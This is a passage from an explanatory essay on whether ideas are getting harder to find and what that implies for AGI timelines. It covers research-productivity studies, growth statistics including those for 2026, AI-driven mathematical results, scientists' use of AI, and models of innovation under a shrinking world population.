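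Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, used earnings data to estimate this effect and concluded that the average ability of researchers had fallen substantially. They think much of the decline in research productivity is temporary, because it comes from research growing as a share of the workforce, which can't continue indefinitely. Allowing for this effect nearly doubles the long-run income growth their model predicts. The one-point adjustment in the table is a cruder correction for the same problem, and most of the decline remains after it. Ekerdt and Wu's result therefore suggests a lower β rather than a β of zero.

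Another possibility is that old fields get harder while new ones keep opening. Corn breeding may be exhausted, but researchers can move to gene editing. In Kurzweil's strong version of this view, as Fisher and Severini describe it, progress is a succession of S-curves, each steeper than the last. Studies of single crops can't rule this out. Figures for the whole economy are a better test because they include the new fields' contributions, and they still show a large decline in research productivity up to 2015. New fields evidently didn't arrive fast enough, or matter enough, to make up for the old ones, though they might in future. A column on the economics site VoxEU compares research to drilling through rock. It says people may have hit a hard patch that will soon give way, but treats the historical trend as the better guide.

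### New estimates from 2025 and 2026

The most serious recent challenge concerns what economists have been measuring. Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy compares research with productivity growth. But researchers first have to produce ideas, and firms then have to turn those ideas into growth. A decline at either stage would look the same in the totals.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of data on US firms to examine separately how R&D leads to ideas, measured by patents, and how ideas lead to growth. The average number of patents per unit of R&D has been rising. Firms whose patenting grows faster also have faster growth in output per worker, and that relationship has stayed fairly steady. But the growth firms achieve after accounting for patents has fallen.

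Patents are an imperfect measure, since a firm can split one idea into several patents or start patenting trivial ones. But if firms had done much of this, the link between patents and productivity should have weakened, and it didn't. A bigger problem is that many important ideas are never patented, including most of basic science. The study is therefore good evidence that commercial invention has held up, but weaker evidence about research in general.

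A study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), also found that the returns to R&D had risen sharply. It attributes slow growth to innovations becoming obsolete sooner. If an improvement used to keep a firm ahead of its rivals for ten years and now does so for five, the firm needs twice as many improvements to stay ahead. Each research project can then be worth more to the firm that pays for it while the economy grows no faster.

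If the problem lies in how firms use ideas, better institutions might fix it. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the problem is that markets have become worse at turning innovations into productivity. Some causes inside research look reversible too. Bloom and colleagues mention evidence in their appendix that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends, which they could avoid by sharing their failures. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* describes a shift towards larger teams, longer projects and less risk, which funders could partly undo. But it also notes that research productivity can be measured in at least five ways, which don't rise and fall together, so reformers would struggle to show that their changes had worked.

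This dispute matters less for AGI than for living standards. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that adding a huge number of AI researchers would transform productivity growth only if a shortage of ideas is holding it back. But researchers could build AGI before the rest of the economy learned to use it. If Fort and colleagues are right, growth could stay disappointing for decades while AI research stayed as productive as ever, as long as somebody kept funding it.

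### Rescher's slowdown and Horgan's plateau

Long before these studies, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that each equal step in science takes more effort than the last. He thought the number of first-rate discoveries grew with the logarithm of total scientific effort. For example, if the first such discovery takes 10 units of effort, the second comes after a total of 100 units and the third after 1,000. A community that puts in 10 units every year makes those discoveries in years 1, 10 and 100. To make them at regular intervals, it has to increase its yearly effort exponentially.

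Rescher's pattern is close to Jones's equation in different units. If λ is 1 and every great discovery improves technology by the same percentage, Jones's equation produces Rescher's pattern once a lot of effort has accumulated. Both imply that science slows down when effort stops growing, but neither implies that it ends.

In *The End of Science* (1996), the science journalist John Horgan made the more drastic claim that scientists had already found the main outlines of nature, such as evolution, relativity, quantum mechanics and the Big Bang, and that later work would mostly fill in details. On this view, at least fundamental science would plateau even if research effort grew, because few or no discoveries of the same importance are left.

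*Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, a column on Horgan's Scientific American blog, connects the findings of Bloom and colleagues to the limits of science. The findings fit Rescher's view better than Horgan's, because chipmakers who put in 18 times the effort still got their doublings, which no amount of effort would have produced in a finished field. But chips and crops are engineering, so these results don't directly test Horgan's claims about the laws of nature.

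According to an essay in Works in Progress, some Romans believed that their agriculture had reached its peak. They were wrong about what was possible, but Europe took more than 1,000 years to surpass Rome's ability to feed large cities. Even when further progress is possible, a prediction that it will stall can hold for a very long time.

Even if Horgan is right about physics, AGI may be no further away. Building a mind requires no new laws of nature, unless Penrose is correct that the brain relies on physics nobody yet understands. To delay AGI, a stall of the kind Horgan describes would have to occur in AI research, for example if the one or two breakthroughs that Hassabis thought AGI would need turned out not to exist.

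### What harder ideas imply for AGI

Jones's equation implies a long stall only if research effort stops growing, or grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay, argues that readers outside economics have often misunderstood Bloom and colleagues on this point. In the chip industry, for example, ideas got harder to find for four decades, but Moore's law continued because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

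The share of people who work in research can't grow forever, and once it stops growing, only a larger population would provide more human researchers. A single field can also grow by drawing researchers from other fields. If one researcher in a thousand works on AI, the field could grow a hundredfold while the total number of researchers stays the same. A general slowdown could therefore begin long before AI research ran short of people.

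Research done by AI also counts as effort, which could change the model's predictions. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of machines, and the amount it does rises in proportion to A. Replacing N with A in Jones's equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, as for chips, progress accelerates, with each doubling of A raising the growth rate by about 74%. If β is 2.5 instead, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 65%, so progress slows even with AI doing all the research.

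Society could also build more machines. In the GovAI talk *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Benjamin Jones described a model in which better technology raises output, people invest the output in more machines, and the machines improve technology further. If machines can do every research task, productivity in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. Jones doesn't take that result literally, and one obstacle he gives is that some essential tasks may resist automation, which would limit growth however fast the other tasks become.

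Even partial automation could make a large difference. If people must still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly, research effort rises at most tenfold. With λ at 1 and β at 3, a tenfold rise lifts growth from 1% to 10% a year, but if effort then stays constant, growth is back to 1% after 30 years. Technology would still become twice as good after 23 years instead of 233, even though the boom would look like a failure judged by the growth rate alone. If AGI required no more than that doubling, researchers would reach it before the boom ended.

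## What growth and science statistics show about recent progress

Researchers can offset rising difficulty with more effort, so the amount of effort alone doesn't show whether progress has slowed. Statistics on research results are better evidence, but they conflict. US technology seems to have improved more slowly since about 1970 than in the fifty years before, but in 2026 AI solved famous mathematical problems at an unprecedented rate.

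### Fifty fast years and fifty slow ones

The economist Tyler Cowen popularised the idea of a long slowdown in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He pointed out that the median American family's income, after inflation, more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 but rose only about 22% over the next 31 years. Cowen argued that the country had used up its "low-hanging fruit": free land, bright children who had never had much schooling, and the great inventions of the late nineteenth century. He considered the internet a real advance but thought much of its value was free entertainment that created few jobs and little revenue. He expected the stagnation to end eventually.

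Median income is a rough guide to technological progress because it also depends on who receives the gains. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economic historian Robert Gordon used total factor productivity instead. The last column of the table shows how long productivity would take to double at each growth rate.

| Period | Growth in US total factor productivity per year | Years to double |
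|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 |

Gordon attributes the fast years to a cluster of inventions, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water. Many of the resulting changes could happen only once. For example, a family that carries its water indoors by hand gains far more from its first tap than from its fifth. Computers produced the revival after 1994, but in Gordon's view they mostly changed offices, communication and entertainment, and changed food, housing and transport much less. He predicted that output per hour would grow by only about 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040.

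Some economists suspect that the statistics leave out the value of free digital services. Chad Syverson tested this in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). By 2015, the slowdown since 2004 had cost the US about $3 trillion a year in output, and estimates of the uncounted benefits of the internet were far smaller. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, whether or not they used digital technology heavily.

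A better objection is that average productivity growth can fall even if technology doesn't slow in any industry. Suppose productivity rises by 3% a year in manufacturing and 1% in services. If services grow from half of the economy to four-fifths, average growth falls from 2% to 1.4%. Dietrich Vollrath argues in *Fully Grown* (2020) that the shift to services explains part of the US slowdown, and that slower growth in the workforce and its education explains much more. But he is explaining growth in income per person, so his result doesn't rule out a slowdown in technology as well.

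The fast growth from 1920 to 1970 may also be the exception. Gordon's estimates for 1890 to 1920 are about as low as those since 1970, so slow growth has preceded a boom before. His figures are also a poor guide to progress in particular fields. The slowest decade in the table includes 2012, when AlexNet's results convinced many researchers that neural networks worked.

### The acceleration that broke off around 1960

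Over thousands of years, economic growth had tended to speed up. Fisher and Severini recount that the mathematician John von Neumann thought accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity". In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a date for something similar. They had fitted a formula to estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years:

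population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

As the year approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the predicted population approaches infinity. That date gave the paper its title, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. The formula was fairly accurate for a few decades, giving 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. For 2020 it gives almost 27 billion, more than three times the real number. The date has now passed, and the world's population is a little over 8 billion.

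Growth of this kind, in which the percentage rate rises as the total rises, is called hyperbolic, unlike exponential growth, in which the rate stays constant. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander explains the pattern as a loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology can feed more people. The loop broke around 1960 because people in richer societies began to have fewer children. World population growth fell from about 2% a year in the 1960s to under 1% now, and economic growth stopped accelerating too.

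If Alexander is right, the world could have left the old trend just because it stopped producing potential researchers at an ever faster rate, even if it hadn't run short of ideas. He also suggests that the acceleration could resume if AI can do research, because people could then turn money directly into researchers without waiting for a generation to grow up.

David Roodman tested the pattern more formally in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. Without its random shocks, his simplest model is

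growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. If B were 0, growth would be exponential. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Output then becomes infinite after 1/(B × g) years, where g is today's growth rate. His median projection reached infinity in 2047.

Roodman concludes that the system is unstable, and he does not expect infinite output. He shows that adding natural resources to the model can turn the explosion into a crash. Growth in 2019 was also already well below the model's curve. For output to reach infinity 28 years after 2019 with B at 0.55, it should have been growing by about 6.5% that year, but it grew by about 3%.

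Alexander's explanation for that gap is more convincing than the run of bad luck that the model allows for, because falling birth rates changed the process that the model assumes has stayed the same. Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that figures for ancient output are little better than guesses, and that history may contain a few separate jumps, such as the Industrial Revolution, rather than one smooth acceleration. Forecasters therefore shouldn't put much weight on 2047, but the break around 1960 rests on much better data.

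### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Economic statistics reflect both discoveries and everything people do to exploit them. Citations are a more direct way to look at science. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to study 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (*Nature*, 2023).

They assumed that when a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors cite the discovery without citing what came before it. When a paper merely builds on earlier work, later authors tend to cite both. For any paper, the CD index compares three numbers, usually counted over the five years after publication:

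CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

- F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

If ten later works split six, two and two, the paper scores (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Scores run from −1, for work that only consolidates earlier work, to 1, for work that replaces it entirely. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

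The average disruptiveness score fell by 92% to 100% for papers between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field, and by 79% to 92% for patents between 1980 and 2010. However, the number of highly disruptive works published each year stayed roughly constant while the number of less disruptive works grew. Even taken at face value, the study's results describe a steady supply of breakthroughs that takes more and more research to maintain.

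Holst and colleagues challenged the result in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the paper gets the top score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Most of these papers did have references that the database had failed to record, and such gaps are more common in older records. If 40% of papers from one year have no recorded references and the rest score 0, the average is 0.4. If better record-keeping cuts that share to 5%, the average falls to 0.05 even though science hasn't changed. Holst and colleagues found that these papers accounted for the reported decline, and that a plotting mistake had hidden them from the original study's charts.

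Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that disruptiveness still falls when they exclude the papers in question. They also said that their critics' database contained nearly three times as many such papers as theirs, and that the critics' own regression showed a significant decline.

Reference lists have also grown longer, which would lower scores even if the records were perfect. Suppose each later work that cites a paper has a 5% chance of also citing any one of the paper's references. If the paper has five references, about 23% of those works will cite at least one of them. With 30 references, about 79% will. Ignoring R, the paper's score falls from 0.55 to −0.57, regardless of how original it is.

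Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, still cited the finding alongside Bloom and colleagues when describing concerns about falling research productivity. The two sides now mainly disagree about how much of the decline remains after correcting for the missing references. Some of it may, but a fall of more than 90% is not a credible measure of what happened to science. The index also needs five years of citations, so nobody can score the discoveries of 2026 until 2031.

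### The productivity and GDP figures for 2026

Economic data arrive much sooner, and recent figures look strong. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. The Bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending and to stronger business investment, which the construction of AI infrastructure helped drive.

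An annual rate of 4.3% means that the economy grew by about 1.1% in three months. Quarterly rates also vary a lot, and the rate for the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2%. More importantly, GDP counts investment when it takes place, so building a data centre adds to this year's output even if the centre turns out to be useless. High investment is therefore evidence that companies expect a lot from AI, but it will take longer to learn whether they are right.

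Output per hour is a more relevant measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and raised the estimate to 2.4% in December. The agency's revised release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), allows a comparison with earlier periods.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
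| Average since early 1947 | 2.2% a year |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% a year |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity has clearly grown faster than in the 2010s, and faster than Gordon predicted, although his forecast covered the whole economy. If output per hour had kept growing at 1.5% a year after 2019, it would now be about 5% lower than it is. But the latest growth figure is only 0.2 percentage points above the average since 1947, less than the 0.3 points that one revision added. Chance could also explain much of the improvement since 2019. If growth in a typical year differs from its underlying rate by 1.5 points, a seven-year average will typically differ from that rate by nearly 0.6 points.

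Output per hour can also grow faster because workers have more capital, even if technology doesn't improve. Suppose capital earns a third of national income, and a building boom raises the growth of capital per hour from 2% to 3.5% a year. Growth in output per hour then rises by a third of the extra 1.5 percentage points, or half a point. Businesses are building an extraordinary number of data centres in 2026, so added capital could account for a large part of the faster growth in the statistics.

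In an analysis mostly completed by June, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity across the economy appears small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Both studies came before the strongest models of the autumn, so they may already understate AI's effect.

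The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. But a single sector has a limited effect on national growth. If it produces a twentieth of national output and its productivity growth rises by six percentage points, growth in the whole economy rises by only 0.3 points. Meanwhile, output per hour in manufacturing fell by 0.1% over the past year.

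This is not unusual for a new technology. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) notes that productivity gains from technological revolutions run into frictions and take time. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but American factories did not get most of the benefit until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned them around electric motors. A flat productivity trend in 2026 is to be expected whether AI is overrated or is as important as electricity and three years into its spread.

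### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics has no such lag, because a proof is finished as soon as someone has found and checked it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

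An older estimate helps show how unusual this pace is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that half took more than about a century to resolve. At that rate, 100 open problems would yield about one solution every 17 months. The lists differ and the older one has its own biases, but neither could account for a roughly ninetyfold difference. If the pace of those six months continued, half of the remaining problems would be solved in under a year, and the count would then have to slow because so few famous old problems would be left.

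AI is solving more than just the problems that a single counterexample can settle. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's October release of 372 results, where *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts it at 21%. The paper also reports that 63% of the results fully solved the problem and another 27% solved special cases.

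Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and failed on nearly ten for each one it advanced. Even if every failure cost as much as a success, the company paid no more than about $11,000 per result, which would cover a mathematician's salary for only a short time. Ideas have suddenly become much cheaper to find, at least in this field.

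Technology has not necessarily sped up nearly as much. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results. One result is a method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly in signal processing, but its advantage over existing methods is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He does expect practical uses once people or AI models understand the new ideas and build on them. Until then, the proofs add almost nothing to total factor productivity.

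The mathematical results are strong evidence against the view that ideas are running out in general. Excellent mathematicians had failed to solve some of these problems for more than a century, and in hindsight a different kind of researcher could have solved many of them. The results are weaker evidence about biology or engineering, where checking an answer requires making something and testing it.

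### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

Scientists outside mathematics also say AI is helping them. Codreanu and colleagues, who work mainly at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and they said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved towards later work such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

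A growing backlog of untested hypotheses is compatible with anything from no progress to a considerable speed-up. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a year and can test ten. AI doubles the number of hypotheses to 20 a year, but the laboratory has the same benches and staff, so it still tests ten. After five years it has 50 untested hypotheses and has run as many experiments as it would have without AI. It may still have learned more, because it could choose the most promising ten each year. How much more depends on how well researchers can tell in advance which hypotheses are promising.

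The survey warrants caution. Hall notes that it recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI, and people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them. Google also sells AI. The same concern applies to OpenAI's study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, where 98% of respondents, all of whom had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They used ChatGPT more modestly, with reading and writing making up over half of the average scientist's research messages. But companies that sell AI have little to gain from reporting a bottleneck, which makes the backlog one of the more believable findings.

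AI may also change what scientists choose to study. Codreanu and colleagues report a shift towards safer questions. Hao, Xu and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) that AI tools helped individual careers but narrowed the range of science as a whole. If these findings are right, scientists could publish more every year but be slower to open new fields to replace exhausted ones.

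Automated laboratories could clear some of the backlog. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these labs can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The labs can also be prohibitively expensive. AI research has an advantage because its experiments are computer programs, so researchers can test a new training method if they have enough chips to run it.

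## Whether a shrinking population would end innovation

Science may come to depend on AI and automated laboratories, because the number of people who can do research could start to fall within a few decades. According to a research summary from MIT, the United Nations expects the world population to start falling in the second half of this century, in the first sustained decline since the bubonic plague of the 1300s.

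A smaller population would have fewer researchers and fewer customers. Having fewer customers matters because developing a product costs the same however many people buy it. If a drug costs $1 billion to develop and 100 million people take it, each has to contribute $10. With 50 million patients, each has to contribute $20, and companies would stop developing drugs that had only just covered their development costs. If both effects are large enough, innovation would fade as the population shrinks.

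### When the world's population will peak

According to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), world population will probably rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then start to fall. The Los Angeles Times reported that John Wilmoth, head of the UN's population division, put the chance of a peak this century at about 80%. Our World in Data was still using the UN's 2024 figures in August 2026. Other researchers expect an earlier peak.

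| Projection | Year of peak | Population at peak |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations (2024) | Mid-2080s | 10.3 billion |
| IIASA, central scenario (2026) | About 2080 | About 10 billion |
| Study in *The Lancet* | 2064 | 9.7 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) | About 2056 | About 9 billion |

The second row comes from *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), in which IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, describes its new projections. *Thoughts on world population day 2026 and what might come next* (2026) quotes the *Lancet* figures.

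In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick give the earliest date for the decline. They think humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself, though the population would still grow for another 30 years or so because the large generations born earlier are still having children. Keeping a population steady in the long run takes about 2.1 children per woman in rich countries, and about 2.2 worldwide because more people die young in poor countries. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) put world fertility at 2.24 and projected that it would fall below 2.1 around 2050.

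In recent data, 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). The data doesn't cover the whole world, but the gap is a good reason to take an earlier population peak seriously.

The projections differ much more after the peak. IIASA's central scenario has 4.2 billion people in 2300, with women having 1.75 children each in the long run. Its other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. Geruso and Spears (2023) point out that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population quickly once the decline began. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is nearly 30% smaller than the one before.

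### Jones's Empty Planet

In Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, a constant number of researchers keeps improving technology for ever, though more and more slowly. His paper *The End of Economic Growth?* (*American Economic Review*, 2022) analyses the case where the number of researchers falls instead. In what Jones calls the "Empty Planet" result, technology then approaches a ceiling while the population shrinks towards zero.

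The equation, again, is

growth rate of A = α × N^λ / A^β

where A is the level of technology, N is the population, λ is how much extra people help and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the population falls at a rate of η (eta) a year, and that technology is improving at a rate of g today. The ceiling follows in four steps.

1. A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. The amount it gains each year is therefore β × A^β × (α × N^λ / A^β). The two A^β terms cancel, which leaves β × α × N^λ, so the yearly gain depends only on the number of people.
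2. Measure technology in units of today's level, so that A is 1 now. The gain in A^β is then β × g in the first year.
3. As the population falls, N^λ shrinks at a rate of λ × η a year, and so does the yearly gain. Gains that start at βg and shrink at that rate add up to βg/(λη), however long people wait.
4. A^β therefore approaches 1 + βg/(λη) and never passes it.

Taking the root gives

ceiling on A = A today × (1 + β × g / (λ × η))^(1/β)

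Suppose the level of technology, A, is 1 today and growing by 2% a year, the population is falling by 1% a year, β is 3 and λ is 1. A³ gains 0.06 in the first year, and later gains shrink by 1% a year, so they add up to 0.06/0.01 = 6. A³ therefore approaches 7, and A approaches the cube root of 7, which is about 1.9, so technology never becomes twice as good as it is today. Half of the remaining improvement comes in the first 43 years.

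Jones's example starts from growth of 1% a year and ends with income per person 60% to 90% above today's. He writes that half of that rise would take 85 to 133 years, but those numbers match a population falling by 0.5% a year. For the 1% annual population decline in his example, his formula gives 49 to 73 years.

Delaying the population decline raises the ceiling on technology only slightly. If the population in the 2% example stays constant for 30 years before it starts to fall, A³ gains an extra 30 × 0.06 = 1.8, and the ceiling rises from 1.9 to 2.1. β matters far more. If ideas did not get harder to find (β = 0), the same decline in population would leave technology about 7.4 times as good as today's, even without the 30-year delay.

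The ceiling could also be extremely high in a particular field. For chips, β was only about 0.2, and density rose by about 35% a year. If the number of chip researchers had started to fall by 1% a year, density could still have risen roughly 30,000-fold under the formula, assuming it hit no physical limit. A ceiling of 1.9 for the whole economy is therefore weak evidence about how far AI could go.

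In a shrinking population, each person gets a larger share of the machines and buildings that earlier generations left behind. Jones argues that this can keep making people richer only if the population falls faster than capital wears out. Populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year, while capital wears out at 3% to 5% a year or more. He also warns that living standards would fall if people gradually forgot what earlier generations knew, a possibility his main model leaves out.

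In the model, innovation stalls because the population keeps shrinking, not because it is small. Technology would keep improving indefinitely in a world that settled at one billion people. But the timing of the end of the decline might matter. In a version where governments can encourage people to have more children, they can restore growth if they act early. If they wait until technology is improving by less than about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to an empty planet, because each additional person's ideas add too little to existing knowledge.

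### Hanson's estimate of the innovation that is left

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by treating innovation as roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he reasons that people use up the easiest improvements first, but a richer world can pursue more improvements. Growth has been roughly exponential, so he infers that the two effects have cancelled out. If the economy shrank to 40% of its peak, people would make at most 40% as many innovations a year. Firms would also lose economies of scale and patch complicated old systems they would once have replaced.

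Another of his posts, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, quantifies this by comparing two economies that start at the same size. One doubles every D years, and the other halves every H years. The shrinking economy's total future output is finite, so the growing one will have produced the same amount after some number of years, T.

- The growing economy produces (D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) in T years.
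- The shrinking economy produces H / ln 2 over all future time.

Setting these equal gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, and therefore

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

If innovation depends on how much the world produces, the whole decline yields as much innovation as T more years of normal growth. Hanson sets D, the economy's doubling time, at 23.9 years, the world average since 1980. He bases H, the economy's halving time during the decline, on population. If women have 1.48 children each, the population halves about every two generations, or 60 years. T is then 23.9 × log₂(1 + 60/23.9), or about 43 years. Hanson assumes the decline will start in 30 years, so the total is about 73 years' worth of innovation at normal growth.

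The table adds a column for a peak 60 years away, close to the UN's date.

| Halving time of the economy (H) | Innovation after the peak (T) | Total if the peak is 30 years away | Total if it is 60 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 | 88 |
| 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 | 103 |
| 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 | 122 |

Making the decline four times slower adds only 34 years to the total, so the result doesn't depend much on H. The date of the peak matters more in this model than in Jones's, because Hanson assumes innovation grows exponentially until then.

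As one reader objected, innovation in a shrinking economy slows down but still continues each year. The total still to come is limited, however, because with H at 60, half of the innovation left at the peak arrives in the next 60 years and half of the remainder in the 60 after that. Hanson expects the pause to last until well after fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later.

When Hanson wrote the post in 2023, he thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before this deadline, and that policies to slow AI down would make it harder. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he had put AI at least a century away. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he later gave 2150 as his best guess for AGI. That is about 127 years after the 2023 post, longer than any of his three totals, so by his own figures the pause would come first.

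He based this view on experience. He left physics for AI research in 1983 because new demonstrations had impressed him, then learned that every decade since 1950 had produced impressive demonstrations. This is a fair warning about demonstrations, but it applies less well to 2026, when programmers hand whole projects to AI and AI proves theorems that people could not.

Hanson has not replaced the 2150 estimate in his recent writing on AI. In his 2026 post *This Time Is Always Different*, he opposes a pause in AI development and describes AIs as humanity's descendants, but gives no date for AGI. One reader thought he had changed his mind about AGI being decades or centuries off, and someone, apparently Hanson, replied, "I said nothing about timescales here."

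### MacAskill's case that stagnation could be long and dangerous

The philosopher William MacAskill brought the demographic argument to a wider audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Like Jones, he argued that progress depends on a growing number of researchers, which can't keep growing indefinitely. He thought technology could stagnate for centuries or longer if AI didn't take over the research in time.

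MacAskill worried less about the lost growth than about the level of technology at which humanity would get stuck. People might already know how to make deadly engineered viruses but not yet how to stop them. He compared humanity to a climber partway up a cliff without a rope, who is still in danger after they stop moving. If the chance of a fatal catastrophe at that level of technology were 0.1% a year, the chance of one within a thousand years would be 63%.

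MacAskill did not think stagnation had to be permanent. A single culture that had many children and valued science could restart growth, and would then make up a growing share of the world. His emphasis has since changed. Wiblin lists a more recent interview in which he discusses AI producing "a century in a decade" of progress.

### More of the world's talent could enter research

In Jones's simple model, the share of people who produce ideas stays the same, but in reality that share could rise a lot. UNESCO, the UN's science and education agency, counted about 1,400 researchers per million people worldwide in 2018, while South Korea had about 8,000. If the whole world matched South Korea, the number of researchers would rise nearly sixfold. If the population then fell by 1% a year, that number would take about 170 years to return to its current level.

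New researchers might be less able on average, as Ekerdt and Wu found in the US. This is less of a concern where talented people have never had the chance to study. Still, the extra researchers would not remove Jones's ceiling. In the example above, a sixfold increase today would raise it from 1.9 to about 3.3, but population decline would still prevent progress beyond that.

### Fertility could recover

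Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see little sign that fertility will recover. They studied 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found that 219 had their own downward trends, none of which was levelling off. Fertility fell most steeply in poor and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. The economists suspect that modern life itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Small changes in behaviour can also have large effects. If half of all women had one child fewer, an average of 1.8 children per woman would fall to 1.3.

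Government spending has not reversed the fall in fertility. Aris reports that Singapore committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in its 2026 financial year, yet its fertility rate had fallen to a record low of 0.87 children per woman in 2025. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect at most a small rebound as women who postponed having children have them. They think fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia and perhaps near 1.5 in northern Europe.

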